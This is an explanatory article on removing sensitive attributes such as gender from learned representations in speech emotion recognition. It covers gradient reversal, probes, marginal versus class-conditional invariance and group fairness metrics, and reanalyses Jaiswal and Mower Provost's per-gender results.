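# Unequal effects of removing sensitive attributes from learned representations

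## How an attribute is removed from a representation

Many machine-learning models turn their input, such as a voice recording or a photograph of a face, into a list of numbers and make a prediction from that list. The list is the model's representation of the input, and it usually contains more information than the prediction needs. For example, a second model can often predict a speaker's gender from a representation computed to recognise emotion. A sensitive attribute is a personal characteristic, such as gender, race or age, that someone wants the representation not to reveal. Invariance training penalises a model when its representation reveals such an attribute. Researchers also call it censoring, adversarial debiasing or fair representation learning, depending on their purpose. Chouldechova and Roth (2018), in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the fairness branch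 of this work to a 2013 paper by Richard Zemel and colleagues.

Hiding an attribute can reduce a model's accuracy more for some groups than for others. In *Privacy Enhanced Multimodal Neural Representations for Emotion Recognition*, Jaiswal and Mower Provost (2019) trained models to judge whether a speaker's activation, on a scale from calm to excited, was low, medium or high. They measured unweighted average recall (UAR), which is the share of each class that the model recognises correctly, averaged over the three classes. Guessing gives 0.33. On MuSE, one of their datasets, with 2,648 utterances from 28 people, the baseline model learned emotion alone and scored 0.65 for men and 0.66 for women. When the model also had to hide gender, the score stayed at 0.65 for men and fell to 0.64 for women. This loss of 0.02 is small, and the paper does not mark it as statistically significant. It is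 an open question whether similar losses occur elsewhere and which group they affect.

### Why an emotion model encodes gender

The baseline model on MuSE was trained without gender labels, but a gender classifier given its representation scored 0.73, where guessing gives 0.5.

Part of the reason is that voice pitch varies with both gender and emotion. Pisanski, Raine and Reby (2020), in *Individual differences in human voice pitch are preserved from speech to screams*, recorded 51 drama and acting students producing eight kinds of sound, from neutral speech to roars and cries of pain. In neutral speech, the men's average pitch ranged from 81 to 153 Hz and the women's from 148 to 260 Hz. The women's fearful speech ranged from 307 to 570 Hz, and some screams were ten times as high as the same person's speech. Yet men's pitch was lower than women's, on average, in all eight kinds of sound.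 The students were simulating emotion, so the exact figures may not apply to ordinary speech. *Voice analytics in the wild* also links higher pitch to anger and happiness as well as to female speakers. A model that uses pitch to detect excitement will therefore also record something about gender.

Models also learn attributes that have almost nothing to do with their task, so shared cues are only part of the explanation. Song and Shmatikov (2019), in *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes*, trained a gender classifier on face images in which gender and race were nearly uncorrelated. They could infer race from its representation 62% of the time, compared with 43% for always guessing the most common race. When they trained the classifier on faces of a single race, accuracy was still 61 to 62%. Features learned for one task seem to be general enough to be useful for others. Similarly, *What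 Do Sound Event Embeddings Reveal?* (2026) reports that audio representations built for general sound recognition still reveal a speaker's gender and identity.

Withholding the attribute from the model does little to remove information about it. Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2024), in *10 Years of Fair Representations*, give the standard example of American ZIP codes, which correlate with ethnicity, so deleting the ethnicity column leaves much of the information in place. In a voice recording, information about gender is part of the audio itself, so there is no column to delete.

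### Gradient reversal

A common remedy is gradient reversal. Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) originally devised it, in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, to make a classifier trained on one kind of image, such as synthetic pictures, work on another, such as real photographs. In the emotion case, the network has three parts.

- An encoder turns the recording into a representation. Jaiswal and Mower Provost's encoder summarises the sound and the words separately and then joins the two summaries.
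- A task classifier reads the representation and predicts the emotion.
- An attribute classifier reads the same representation and predicts the speaker's gender.

Each training step begins as usual, with a recording passing through the encoder and both classifiers making predictions. Comparing these predictions with the true labels gives two errors, or losses. Backpropagation then computes gradients, which show how to change each parameter to reduce a loss, and passes them back from the classifiers towards the encoder. The gradients are used to adjust the task classifier to recognise emotion better and the attribute classifier to recognise gender better.

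The encoder receives gradients from both classifiers. The task classifier's gradient arrives unchanged, so the encoder learns to keep information that helps predict emotion. The gradient from the attribute classifier, which predicts gender, first passes through a gradient reversal layer. This layer copies its input on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass, where λ is a positive number that the researcher picks. The encoder therefore moves in the direction that makes the attribute classifier worse at predicting gender. Without the minus sign, the encoder would push men's and women's representations further apart.

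In one line, the objective is

E = L(emotion) − λ · L(gender)

where L stands for a loss. The encoder and the task classifier try to make E small. The attribute classifier tries to make it large, which it can only do by lowering its own loss. Training looks for a balance point between the two sides, at which the representation is good for emotion and as bad as possible for gender.

The value of λ sets how much weight the encoder's training gives to hiding gender relative to recognising emotion. At λ = 0 the encoder learns exactly as the baseline model's does. At high values it may discard useful information about emotion because that information also helps predict gender. Jaiswal and Mower Provost tried values from 0.3 to 1 and found that raising λ did not always hide gender better. With audio from MuSE, a gender classifier that they trained afterwards scored 0.61 at λ = 0.5, 0.55 at λ =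 0.75 and 0.59 at λ = 1. They suspect overfitting at the highest setting.

That later classifier is a probe, a separate model trained to recover the attribute from the finished representation. *Different Speech Translation Models Encode and Translate Speaker Gender Differently* (2025) uses probe accuracy to measure how well a speech model encodes gender. A probe is necessary because the encoder was trained to make the network's own attribute classifier fail, so that classifier's failure is weak evidence that the attribute is gone. A newly trained classifier often does better, as Elazar and Goldberg found in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (2018). Even when a probe performs at chance level, a different probe might still recover the attribute.

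The other two main methods are distribution matching and erasure. Distribution matching uses no opposing classifier and instead penalises a measured distance between the groups' representations, in the simplest version the distance between their averages. Erasure modifies an existing representation. *LEACE* (2023), by Nora Belrose and colleagues, removes the directions that correlate with the attribute so that no linear classifier can detect it, while changing the representation as little as possible. A nonlinear classifier may still detect the attribute.

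### Marginal and class-conditional invariance

All these methods try to give the representation the same distribution in every group, either across all people (marginal invariance) or among people with the same true label (class-conditional invariance).

Suppose a representation is a single number, either high or low, used to tell excited speakers from calm ones. The data contain 100 women, 60 of them excited, and 100 men, 30 of them excited, so the base rate of excitement is 60% for women and 30% for men. A perfect encoder gives "high" to every excited speaker and "low" to every calm one. This representation is class-conditionally invariant because women and men in the same class get the same value. It is not marginally invariant, because 60% of women get "high" but only 30% of men do. Guessing that a speaker with a "high" is a woman would therefore be right two-thirds of the time.

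To reach marginal invariance, the encoder has to equalise those shares, for example at 45% each. It then has to give "low" to 15 excited women and "high" to 15 calm men. As a result, every excited man gets "high", but only 45 of the 60 excited women do. If the base rates were equal, the perfect encoder would satisfy both conditions.

Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?*, connect each condition to a familiar standard of fairness. Marginal invariance guarantees demographic parity, meaning the model makes positive predictions at the same rate in every group. Class-conditional invariance guarantees equalized odds, meaning the error rates are the same in every group. Marginal invariance is the usual target, and gradient reversal as described above aims at it, because the attribute classifier compares all women with all men regardless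 of their true emotions. When base rates differ between groups, aiming for marginal invariance reduces accuracy.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) applied LEACE to image representations and found that the attribute was no longer linearly detectable across the whole population but was still detectable among people with the same label. They also prove that when a binary label and a binary attribute are associated, a representation can prevent linear detection of the attribute both across the population and among people with the same label only if it also loses its linear signal about the task.

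### Privacy, fairness and robustness

Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, define the general problem as finding a representation from which the best possible predictor of the label makes few errors and the best possible predictor of the attribute makes many. They list privacy, fairness and transfer to new domains as separate uses. Because all three uses share the same mathematical problem, people can easily mistake success at one for success at another.

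For privacy, the goal is that nobody who obtains the representation can recover the attribute. Jaiswal and Mower Provost consider a phone that computes the representation and sends it to a server, where an eavesdropper might read it. The natural test is to train the strongest possible probe to recover the attribute. Even the best possible removal may leave some information about the attribute, because the task label may itself reveal it. In an example from He and colleagues, a hospital shares representations of chest X-rays so that others can detect a collapsed lung. Whether the patient had a chest tube is private, but the diagnosis alone makes a tube more or less likely, and no erasure that preserves the diagnosis can remove that information.

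Fairness can mean that a model treats groups equally, for instance by giving them favourable decisions at the same rate, or that it is equally accurate for each group, and a probe measures neither. Parikh and colleagues found large differences between probe and fairness results on Dutch, a standard tabular dataset from which they had removed half the positive cases in the group that had fewer. Enforcing marginal invariance nearly hid the attribute, lowering their best probe's score from 0.77 to 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. It also reduced the difference in the groups' rates of positive predictions from 0.30 to 0.01. But the equalized-odds gap, which compares the groups' error rates, grew from 0.05 to 0.31. Class-conditional invariance gave roughly the reverse, with an equalized-odds gap of 0.03 and a probe score of 0.68.

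Robustness means that the model ignores a misleading cue, one that predicts the label in the training data but not elsewhere. If most of the excited speakers in a training set are women, a model can do well there by treating a female voice as a sign of excitement, but it will then misjudge calm women elsewhere. Gradient reversal began with this aim. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, wanted a representation with no information about which dataset an input came from, and they judged it by accuracy on the new dataset. Removing the attribute is only a means to accuracy on new data. If a model's representation contains gender but the model doesn't use it, the model is robust without being private. Parikh and colleagues point out that a model that ignores an attribute can also make different predictions for different groups on average, because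 the true labels differ.

### Three questions about who loses

Whatever the aim, an experiment that compares groups before and after removal can show whether the groups were unequal at baseline, whether each group lost or gained, and whether one group lost more than the other. These three results are independent of one another.

Another of Jaiswal and Mower Provost's datasets, MSP-Improv, consists largely of improvised scenes. Their baseline model, which predicted activation from sound alone, scored 0.65 for men and 0.62 for women, a gap of 0.03. After they tried to hide gender, the scores fell to 0.64 and 0.57. Men lost 0.01 and women lost 0.05, a difference in change of 0.04. In this case the gap also widened, to 0.07, so a reader who saw only the gaps would at least suspect that something had gone wrong for women.

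The gap in the MuSE scores would give no such warning. Women led by 0.01 before removal and men led by 0.01 after, so the gap stayed the same size even though recognition had worsened for women and not for men. A shrinking gap can also mislead, because it may mean either that the worse-served group improved or that the better-served group got worse while the other gained nothing, which is known as levelling down. Distinguishing these cases requires each group's scores before and after removal.

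## How differences between groups are measured in emotion recognition

Emotion datasets describe what a speaker expresses using either scales or categories. Besides activation, which many papers call arousal, the most common scale is valence, which runs from negative to positive. Furious shouting and delighted cheering are both high in activation but sit at opposite ends of valence. Categories include anger, happiness, sadness and neutral. Researchers can also divide a scale into bands, as Jaiswal and Mower Provost did with activation, and score a model as if the bands were categories.

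Nobody can observe the emotion directly, so the "true" label is a summary of what listeners thought they heard. In MSP-Podcast, a large collection of podcast speech, at least five people rated each utterance on seven-point scales. *An Inter-Speaker Fairness-Aware Speech Emotion Regression Framework* (Chou, Chien and colleagues, 2024) uses the average rating as the label. For emotion categories, datasets usually use the label with the most votes. A model's accuracy therefore measures how well it agrees with a particular set of raters.

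### Labels depend on who is listening

Chien and Lee (2023), in *Achieving Fair Speech Emotion Recognition via Perceptual Fairness*, examined how much emotion labels reflect the raters' gender. They used IEMOCAP, a set of recorded conversations between pairs of actors, which two men and four women had labelled. Across 7,362 utterances, the male raters' consensus matched the voted label 81% of the time and the female raters' consensus 60%. The men's consensus matched more often for neutral speech (90% versus 35%), but the women's matched more often for frustration (76% versus 29%).

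The choice of raters also changes how accurate a model appears. A plain neural network recognised anger with an F1 score (explained below) of 0.76 when the target was the men's ratings and 0.67 when it was the women's.

Labels sometimes lean towards women's judgements rather than men's. In *An Investigation of Group versus Individual Fairness*, Chien and Lee (2024) compared the women's consensus and the men's consensus with the voted label on BIIC-Podcast, which has 170 hours of Taiwanese Mandarin and 89 raters. The women's consensus matched the label 70% of the time, and the men's 64%.

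These figures concern the gender of the listener. They do not show whether listeners judge male and female speakers by different standards, which would distort an accuracy gap between the speakers. There is some evidence of such double standards in other kinds of judgement. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 400 studies, cites a listening experiment in which people more often took men's speech as a sign of Alzheimer's disease. It also cites findings that listeners judge emotion more accurately in speakers from their own culture.

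Suppose raters hear 100 calm men and 100 calm women, and mislabel 20 of the women as excited because their voices are higher. A model that recognises calm speech perfectly will agree with the labels for all of the men but only 80% of the women. A model that has learned the raters' bias will score 100% for both. If invariance training stops this second model from using gender, and so from copying the raters, women's measured accuracy may drop by 20 points even though the model now judges them correctly. A measured drop in accuracy for one group may therefore be partly a loss of agreement with biased labels, and none of the measures below can distinguish this from a real decline in recognising emotion.

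### Measures for a single model

Let Y be the true label, Ŷ the model's prediction and G the speaker's group. For an emotion class c, the true-positive rate, also called recall, is the share of a group's class-c items that the model labels correctly:

TPR_c(g) = P(Ŷ = c | Y = c, G = g)

The false-positive rate is the share of the group's other items that the model wrongly labels as c:

FPR_c(g) = P(Ŷ = c | Y ≠ c, G = g)

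A group's UAR is its average true-positive rate over the C classes:

UAR(g) = (1/C) · Σ_c TPR_c(g)

Unweighted average recall (UAR) gives every class equal weight, so a model cannot get a high UAR by always predicting the most common emotion. But two groups can have the same UAR even when the model makes opposite errors on them. If a model recognises anger in 50% of angry women and sadness in 90% of sad women, and these rates are swapped for men, both groups have a UAR of 0.70.

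Comparing the groups class by class avoids this problem. Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, a comparison of 13 ways to reduce gender bias in speech emotion recognition, combine the differences as a root mean square:

TPR gap = √[(1/C) · Σ_c (TPR_c(women) − TPR_c(men))²]

In the example just given, the TPR gap is 0.40 although the UAR gap is zero. But squaring removes the sign, so readers cannot tell from the TPR gap which group the model serves worse. The gaps in false-positive rate and F1 use the same formula and have the same weakness.

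F1 combines recall with precision, the share of items labelled c that really belong to c:

F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall)

Precision depends on the base rate, so F1 can differ between groups with identical error rates. Suppose 60% of women and 30% of men in a dataset are excited, and a model has a true-positive rate of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. Its F1 for excitement is 0.83 for women and 0.71 for men. F1 is lower for men because excitement is rarer among them, so false positives make up a larger share of the model's "excited" predictions.

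The demographic parity gap ignores the true labels:

parity gap for class c = |P(Ŷ = c | women) − P(Ŷ = c | men)|

EMO-Debias uses a variant of the parity gap that takes, for each emotion, the largest deviation of any group's prediction rate from the overall rate. It then squares these deviations, sums them over the emotions and takes the square root. Its parity gaps are therefore calculated differently from its TPR gaps, and their sizes are not directly comparable.

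A model can satisfy demographic parity while its errors become less equal between groups. In the earlier example of marginal invariance, the encoder missed a quarter of the excited women but none of the excited men. Lin and colleagues observed this in practice when adversarial training shrank the parity gap but widened the error gaps.

With several emotions, equalized odds requires that, for every true class c and every predicted class k,

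P(Ŷ = k | Y = c, women) = P(Ŷ = k | Y = c, men)

Equalized odds covers mistakes as well as correct answers. A model that mistakes angry women for happy and angry men for neutral violates it even if the model recognises anger equally often in both. But the condition relies on the labels, so any rater bias affects it too. It also doesn't measure quality. Lin and colleagues point out in their 2026 survey that a classifier that gives every speaker the same label satisfies both equalized odds and demographic parity. They also note that conclusions about fairness can reverse when a decision threshold moves. Where researchers cut an activation scale into bands, the position of the cuts may therefore affect which group appears to do worse.

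Work on faces often uses a ratio instead of a difference. Xu, White and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Bias and Fairness in Facial Expression Recognition*, add up each group's true-positive rates over all the expressions and divide the lowest total by the highest. This is the same as

fairness ratio = UAR(worst group) / UAR(best group)

A ratio of 1 means the groups have equal scores. For the MSP-Improv scores given earlier, the ratio falls from 0.95 before the attempt to hide gender to 0.89 after it. Good and bad models can have the same ratio. Scores of 0.45 and 0.50 give 0.90, and so do scores of 0.81 and 0.90. With three or more groups, the ratio uses only the best and worst scores. As with UAR, opposite errors in different classes can cancel out.

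The choice among these measures can decide which model looks fairest. Schmitz, Ahmed and Cao (2022), in *Bias and Fairness on Multimodal Emotion Detection Algorithms*, trained models on the sound, text and video of IEMOCAP, separately and in combination. The text model had the smallest gender differences in F1 and true-positive rate, but the audio model had the smallest gender difference in how often it predicted each emotion. The video model was the most biased by F1, while the model combining text and video was the most biased by the other two measures. The video model was right only 23% of the time on five emotions, where guessing gives 20%, so even a small gender gap would have meant little for that model.

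### Why a pooled score can mislead

Many papers report one score for all speakers. Suppose a dataset has two emotion classes, A and B, with most of the men's recordings in A and most of the women's in B, and the model does badly on each group's more common class.

| | Class A recognised | Class B recognised | UAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 36 of 90 (0.40) | 10 of 10 (1.00) | 0.70 |
| Women | 10 of 10 (1.00) | 36 of 90 (0.40) | 0.70 |
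| Everyone | 46 of 100 (0.46) | 46 of 100 (0.46) | 0.46 |

The pooled unweighted average recall (UAR) is 0.46, worse than guessing, even though each group has a UAR of 0.70. Each group's UAR weights the classes equally, but within each class, the pooled UAR gives more weight to the group with more items. If each group had 50 items per class and the same recalls, the pooled UAR would be 0.70. A change in the mix of test recordings can therefore look like harm to people when the model performs exactly as before on each group.

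A pooled score can also hide harm to one group. Suppose that after removal the model recognises 45 of the men's 90 class-A items instead of 36, but only 6 of their 10 class-B items instead of all 10. The men's UAR falls from 0.70 to 0.55 and the women's results stay the same, yet the pooled UAR rises from 0.46 to 0.485.

### The difference in change

Because a gap describes only one model, measuring the effect of removal takes each group's score from before and after it:

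change(g) = score after removal(g) − score before removal(g)

difference in change = change(women) − change(men)

A negative result, such as the −0.04 on MSP-Improv, means that women fared worse than men. In their survey, Lin and colleagues use the same calculation to define fairness under noise, which requires that added noise not lower one group's score much more than another's. They take the absolute value, so the result again doesn't show which group fared worse.

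The difference between groups in how much their scores changed does not show whether any group was harmed. Suppose a baseline model scores 0.70 for men and 0.60 for women. The table gives three possible results of removing gender from the model's representations.

| | Men | Women | Gap | Men's change | Women's change | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | | | |
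| Women improve | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.04 | 0 | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| Levelling down | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.04 | −0.06 | 0 | +0.06 |
| Both lose | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.06 | +0.06 |

The final gap and the difference in change are identical in all three cases, because the difference in change is the amount by which the signed gap moved. Readers can distinguish the cases only by the two columns showing each group's own change. If a study publishes only the signed gaps before and after removal, readers can therefore work out which group lost more relative to the other, but not whether either group lost anything.

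How much accuracy a group loses can also depend on its accuracy under the baseline model. If that accuracy is already close to chance, it has little room to fall, so a small loss may reflect poor baseline results.

### Speakers, utterances and smaller groups

Researchers can average a group's accuracy over utterances or over speakers, and the results can differ. For example, a test set might contain ten women, one with 500 utterances and nine with 50 each. If the model is right 40% of the time for the first woman and 70% of the time for each of the others, its accuracy for women is 54% averaged over utterances and 67% averaged over speakers. The utterance average describes the model's performance on the recordings, while the speaker average is closer to what a typical woman in the test set would experience.

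Utterances from one person resemble each other, so 500 utterances from one woman carry less information about women than single utterances from 500 women would. The 2026 survey recommends calculating uncertainty by resampling whole speakers rather than individual utterances. With few speakers, a group difference may be only a difference between individuals. In the study by Schmitz and colleagues, all the test recordings came from one man and one woman in a single session of IEMOCAP, so its gender differences are differences between two people.

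Emotion predictions can differ far more between individual speakers than between genders. Chou and colleagues compared average predictions on MSP-Podcast, on a scale from −1 to 1. For activation, the men's and women's averages each lay about 0.03 from the overall average, while the averages of individual speakers lay 0.17 from it. Some of this variation is real, since the human ratings also varied, by about 0.01 for gender and 0.12 for speakers, but the model's predictions varied more in both cases. Adding a penalty for gender differences during training barely changed the figure for individual speakers.

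Reducing a group difference can make the treatment of individuals less consistent. Chien and Lee (2024) trained emotion models to hide the rater's gender and measured consistency, or how similarly the models treat utterances with similar representations. As they applied the training to more of the utterances on which male and female raters disagreed, the differences related to rater gender shrank, but consistency fell. The fall was generally under 4% on IEMOCAP and reached about 20% on BIIC-Podcast, which has many more raters.

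Averages by gender or by race can also hide differences between subgroups defined by both. Suppose accuracy is 0.5 for Black women and white men, and 0.7 for Black men and white women, with equal numbers of each. Women and men both average 0.6, as do Black and white speakers, so comparing groups by gender or race alone would show no difference. Measuring accuracy for each combination reveals the differences, but each combination contains fewer people, so its score is less certain.

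Nearly all of this research labels gender as male or female. Lin and colleagues list this among the limitations of EMO-Debias, and Xu and colleagues left out images whose gender label was "unsure". Researchers often lack the data to use other categories. The 2026 survey cites an audit of 66 open speech collections, which found that more than a third gave no information on speakers' gender and none mentioned non-binary speakers. Existing experiments therefore cannot show how removing gender affects people outside the two labels.

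### Proposals from 2026

Ogunnubi, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Explainable Speech Emotion Recognition*, argue that the usual measures treat attributes one at a time and give only relative scores. For their alternative, weighted attribute fairness, they train a second model to predict the emotion model's loss for each recording and each emotion. The loss is large when the emotion model confidently gives a wrong answer. The second model's inputs are the speaker's sex, race, ethnicity and age group, together with 100 numbers taken from the emotion model's representation. Each attribute is coded as 1 for the group they call privileged, such as men, and −1 for the other. The weight that the second model learns for an attribute is that attribute's fairness score. Zero means no effect, a positive weight means more error for the privileged group, and a negative weight means more error for the other.

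The first test of the method used artificial data with known biases. The method's scores had a correlation of 0.82 with the true dependence between attributes and errors. The correlation was nearly as strong for false-positive rates, at −0.79, but weaker for equal opportunity (0.59) and demographic parity (−0.63). The second test used two speech models, HuBERT and WavLM, which had been trained further on CREMA-D, a set of acted emotional sentences. In both models, errors were higher for women on anger, disgust, sadness and neutral speech. The largest weights, however, were for happiness, at 0.14 and 0.18 against men, a contrast that a single overall gap would have obscured.

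The method has weaknesses for studying removal. The 100 numbers from the representation may encode gender and so account for errors that would otherwise add to the weight for sex. After invariance training they should encode less of it, so the weight for sex could grow even if nobody's errors changed. A model with one weight per attribute also cannot capture a pattern that appears only in combinations of attributes. In the example of Black and white men and women above, a linear model would give both attributes a weight of zero. The paper describes the second model as linear in one place and as having a hidden layer in another. If it has a hidden layer, the meaning of a single weight is less clear.

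The survey by Lin and colleagues proposes better reporting instead of a new score. It asks researchers to document three things about their data:

- the recording conditions, including the microphone or telephone channel, since telephone compression degrades women's speech more than men's
- the speakers' language variety and proficiency
- the demographics of the people who supplied the labels

It also recommends publishing each group's performance and a summary of the spread, so that disparities are visible before anyone tries to reduce them.

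## The 2020 experiment that tested the question directly

Jaiswal and Mower Provost published separate scores for men and women from sixteen pairs of emotion models. Each pair had a baseline model and one trained to hide the speaker's gender. They posted the study in 2019, and the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence published it in 2020.

The 2020 experiment was mainly about privacy, and only one of its seven research questions compared the effects on men and women. The researchers expected hiding gender to affect the two groups unevenly. They found that it did, but that the pattern varied by dataset and kind of model. They advised checking that a privacy-enhanced model does not harm one group more than the other.

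### Recordings, labels and training

The experiment used four datasets, but the study gives the number of men and women only for IEMOCAP. The numbers for MuSE come from Jaiswal's doctoral dissertation, *Implicit Design Choices and Their Impact on Emotion Recognition Model Development* (2023). Those for MSP-Improv come from a later paper by Jaiswal and Mower Provost, *Human-Imitating Metrics for Training and Evaluating Privacy Preserving Emotion Recognition Models* (2021).

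| Dataset | Kind of speech | Speakers | Utterances | Inputs tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP-Improv | Actors, mostly improvising | 6 men, 6 women | 8,438 | Sound |
| MSP-Podcast | Podcasts | Not stated | 13,555 | Sound |
| IEMOCAP | Actors in pairs, half scripted | 5 men, 5 women | 10,039 | Sound, text, both |
| MuSE | Students' monologues | 19 men, 9 women | 2,648 | Sound, text, both |

Only IEMOCAP and MuSE had transcripts made by people. MSP-Podcast had none, and the automatic transcripts of MSP-Improv contained too many errors to use. This left eight combinations of dataset and input. Jaiswal and Mower Provost trained models for activation and for valence on each, giving sixteen comparisons.

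The researchers averaged the raters' scores for each utterance and divided the averages into low, medium and high. The medium band ran from 2.75 to 3.25 on the five-point scale of IEMOCAP and MSP-Improv. It was also half a point wide on MSP-Podcast's seven-point scale, and one point wide on MuSE's nine-point scale. Because the medium band is so narrow, a small disagreement with the raters can count as a complete error.

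The sound models received the energy in 40 frequency bands, measured every hundredth of a second. Jaiswal and Mower Provost first rescaled these measurements to have the same average and spread for every speaker. This probably removed some of the difference between men's and women's voices before training, so the experiment shows the effect of hiding the remaining difference. The text models received each word as 300 numbers from word2vec, an existing method for representing word meanings.

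The researchers divided the speakers into five groups and tested on each group in turn, so no test speaker appeared in that model's training data. They trained every model three times from different random starting points and averaged the predictions. To hide gender, they used gradient reversal, and they kept only models whose own gender classifier did no better than guessing on a separate set of validation recordings.

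### Scores for men and women

The tables below give unweighted average recall (UAR), on which guessing would score 0.33. The last column, which is not in the study, is the women's change minus the men's, so a negative number means the change was worse for women.

**Activation**

| Input | Dataset | Men | Women | Difference in change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | MSP-Improv | 0.65 → 0.64 | 0.62 → 0.57 | −0.04 |
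| Sound | MSP-Podcast | 0.69 → 0.68 | 0.70 → 0.69 | 0 |
| Sound | IEMOCAP | 0.66 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.70 | −0.01 |
| Sound | MuSE | 0.61 → 0.58 | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0 |
| Text | IEMOCAP | 0.51 → 0.55 | 0.52 → 0.56 | 0 |
| Text | MuSE | 0.54 → 0.58 | 0.56 → 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Both | IEMOCAP | 0.66 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.69 | −0.01 |
| Both | MuSE | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.66 → 0.64 | −0.02 |

**Valence**

| Input | Dataset | Men | Women | Difference in change |
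|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | MSP-Improv | 0.53 → 0.51 | 0.49 → 0.49 | +0.02 |
| Sound | MSP-Podcast | 0.56 → 0.55 | 0.57 → 0.56 | 0 |
| Sound | IEMOCAP | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.61 → 0.62 | +0.01 |
| Sound | MuSE | 0.50 → 0.48 | 0.47 → 0.47 | +0.02 |
| Text | IEMOCAP | 0.64 → 0.67 | 0.65 → 0.68 | 0 |
| Text | MuSE | 0.68 → 0.70 | 0.69 → 0.71 | 0 |
| Both | IEMOCAP | 0.67 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | −0.02 |
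| Both | MuSE | 0.67 → 0.64 | 0.66 → 0.65 | +0.02 |

For activation, women fared worse than men in five of the eight comparisons, and the other three were ties. For valence, men fared worse in four, women fared worse in one, and three were ties. This tally, the last column, and the other counts and averages in this section were calculated from the published scores; Jaiswal and Mower Provost do not report them.

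The clearest reversal is on MSP-Improv. Hiding gender lowered performance by 0.05 for women and 0.01 for men when the model predicted activation, but when it predicted valence, performance fell by 0.02 for men and did not fall for women. The speakers and recordings were the same in both cases, so the women's loss cannot be due to their voices alone and must also depend on what the model predicts. Jaiswal and Mower Provost do not explain the change.

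In the text model for activation on MuSE, both groups' scores improved, but women's rose by only 0.01, compared with 0.04 for men. Across all sixteen comparisons, men's scores fell in seven and rose in six, while women's fell in eight and rose in six. Men gained 0.002 on average and women lost 0.002, so hiding gender had almost no average effect on either group.

Hiding gender shrank the gap between men and women in six comparisons, widened it in two and left it the same in eight, which on its own would suggest a mild benefit. But three of the six reductions happened only because results got worse for the group that had been doing better. On MuSE, for example, the gap in predicting valence from sound fell from 0.03 to 0.01 only because the score for men fell by 0.02.

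### Why did the text models improve?

All four text-only models improved for both genders, by 0.01 to 0.04. Jaiswal and Mower Provost suggest that hiding gender made these models more robust by stopping them from learning unreliable links between gender and emotion.

Their 2021 paper gives some reason to doubt this. They trained BERT, a larger language model, to judge valence from IEMOCAP's transcripts. Hiding gender raised its overall score from 0.648 to 0.671, a gain similar to the earlier one. But when Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested the same models on MuSE, the version that hid gender scored 0.532, while the ordinary version scored 0.577. A model that had dropped unreliable cues should have done better on unfamiliar data. The paper doesn't report emotion scores by gender, so it cannot show whether men and women were affected equally.

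Hiding an attribute other than gender has helped models on unfamiliar data. In another chapter of the dissertation, Jaiswal trained models on MuSE to hide whether a speaker was under stress, then tested them on IEMOCAP. The activation score using both sound and text rose from 0.42 to 0.46.

The text gains might also have little to do with gender, because any second training goal can keep a network from fitting its training data too closely. The study has no control for this, such as giving each speaker a random label and training the model to hide that instead. If the scores rose by the same amount with random labels, hiding gender would not be the reason for the gains.

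### How much information about gender remained

Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested whether they had hidden gender by training a probe on the representations of other recordings labelled by gender, as an attacker with access to the encoder could. The study reports one minus the probe's score, but the table gives the score itself, where 0.5 is what guessing would achieve.

| Input | Dataset | Activation models | Valence models |
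|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | MSP-Improv | 0.65 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.52 |
| Sound | MSP-Podcast | 0.68 → 0.56 | 0.58 → 0.53 |
| Sound | IEMOCAP | 0.70 → 0.57 | 0.61 → 0.55 |
| Sound | MuSE | 0.67 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.54 |
| Text | IEMOCAP | 0.61 → 0.52 | 0.59 → 0.54 |
| Text | MuSE | 0.62 → 0.53 | 0.55 → 0.53 |
| Both | IEMOCAP | 0.70 → 0.59 | 0.68 → 0.55 |
| Both | MuSE | 0.69 → 0.57 | 0.62 → 0.54 |

The probe predicted gender less well after removal in every case, but it still did better than chance, even though each network's own gender classifier had fallen to chance on the validation recordings. The emotion scores therefore show how much performance drops when gender is only partially hidden. Hiding it completely might increase the drop and distribute it differently.

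The amount of gender information removed does not predict the women's losses. For activation, the probe's score fell by 0.12 on MSP-Podcast and women lost 0.01, while on MSP-Improv the probe's score fell by only 0.09 but women lost 0.05.

Jaiswal and Mower Provost also tried separate gender classifiers for the sound and the text, instead of one for the combined representation. This hid gender slightly better, by 0.01 or 0.02 on the probe's score. They report only overall emotion scores for this version. On IEMOCAP, the scores for activation and valence were both 0.02 lower than with a single gender classifier.

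### How strong is the evidence?

Most of the differences in change are small enough for rounding to matter. Each one combines four scores rounded to two decimals, and each score can be off by 0.005, so the result can be off by as much as 0.02. Three of the ten non-zero differences are 0.01, so even their direction is uncertain. Another five are 0.02 and could be close to zero. Rounding cannot explain the other two, the −0.04 on MSP-Improv and the −0.03 for text on MuSE. Both are for activation, and women fared worse in both. The true differences in the six ties could also be as large as 0.02.

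The small number of speakers is a bigger problem. MSP-Improv has only six women, IEMOCAP five and MuSE nine. An average loss of 0.05 for women on MSP-Improv could mean that each of them lost 0.05, or that one lost roughly 0.30 and the other five lost nothing. The study does not report scores for individual speakers, so readers can't tell which happened.

Jaiswal and Mower Provost tested whether each score had changed significantly, correcting for multiple tests. They concluded that hiding gender generally had no significant effect on emotion recognition, apart from some improvements. But they did not test whether the women's change differed from the men's, and separate tests for each group cannot show this. For example, if men's scores rise just enough to be significant and women's rise slightly less, only the men's change is significant, even though the two changes are almost the same.

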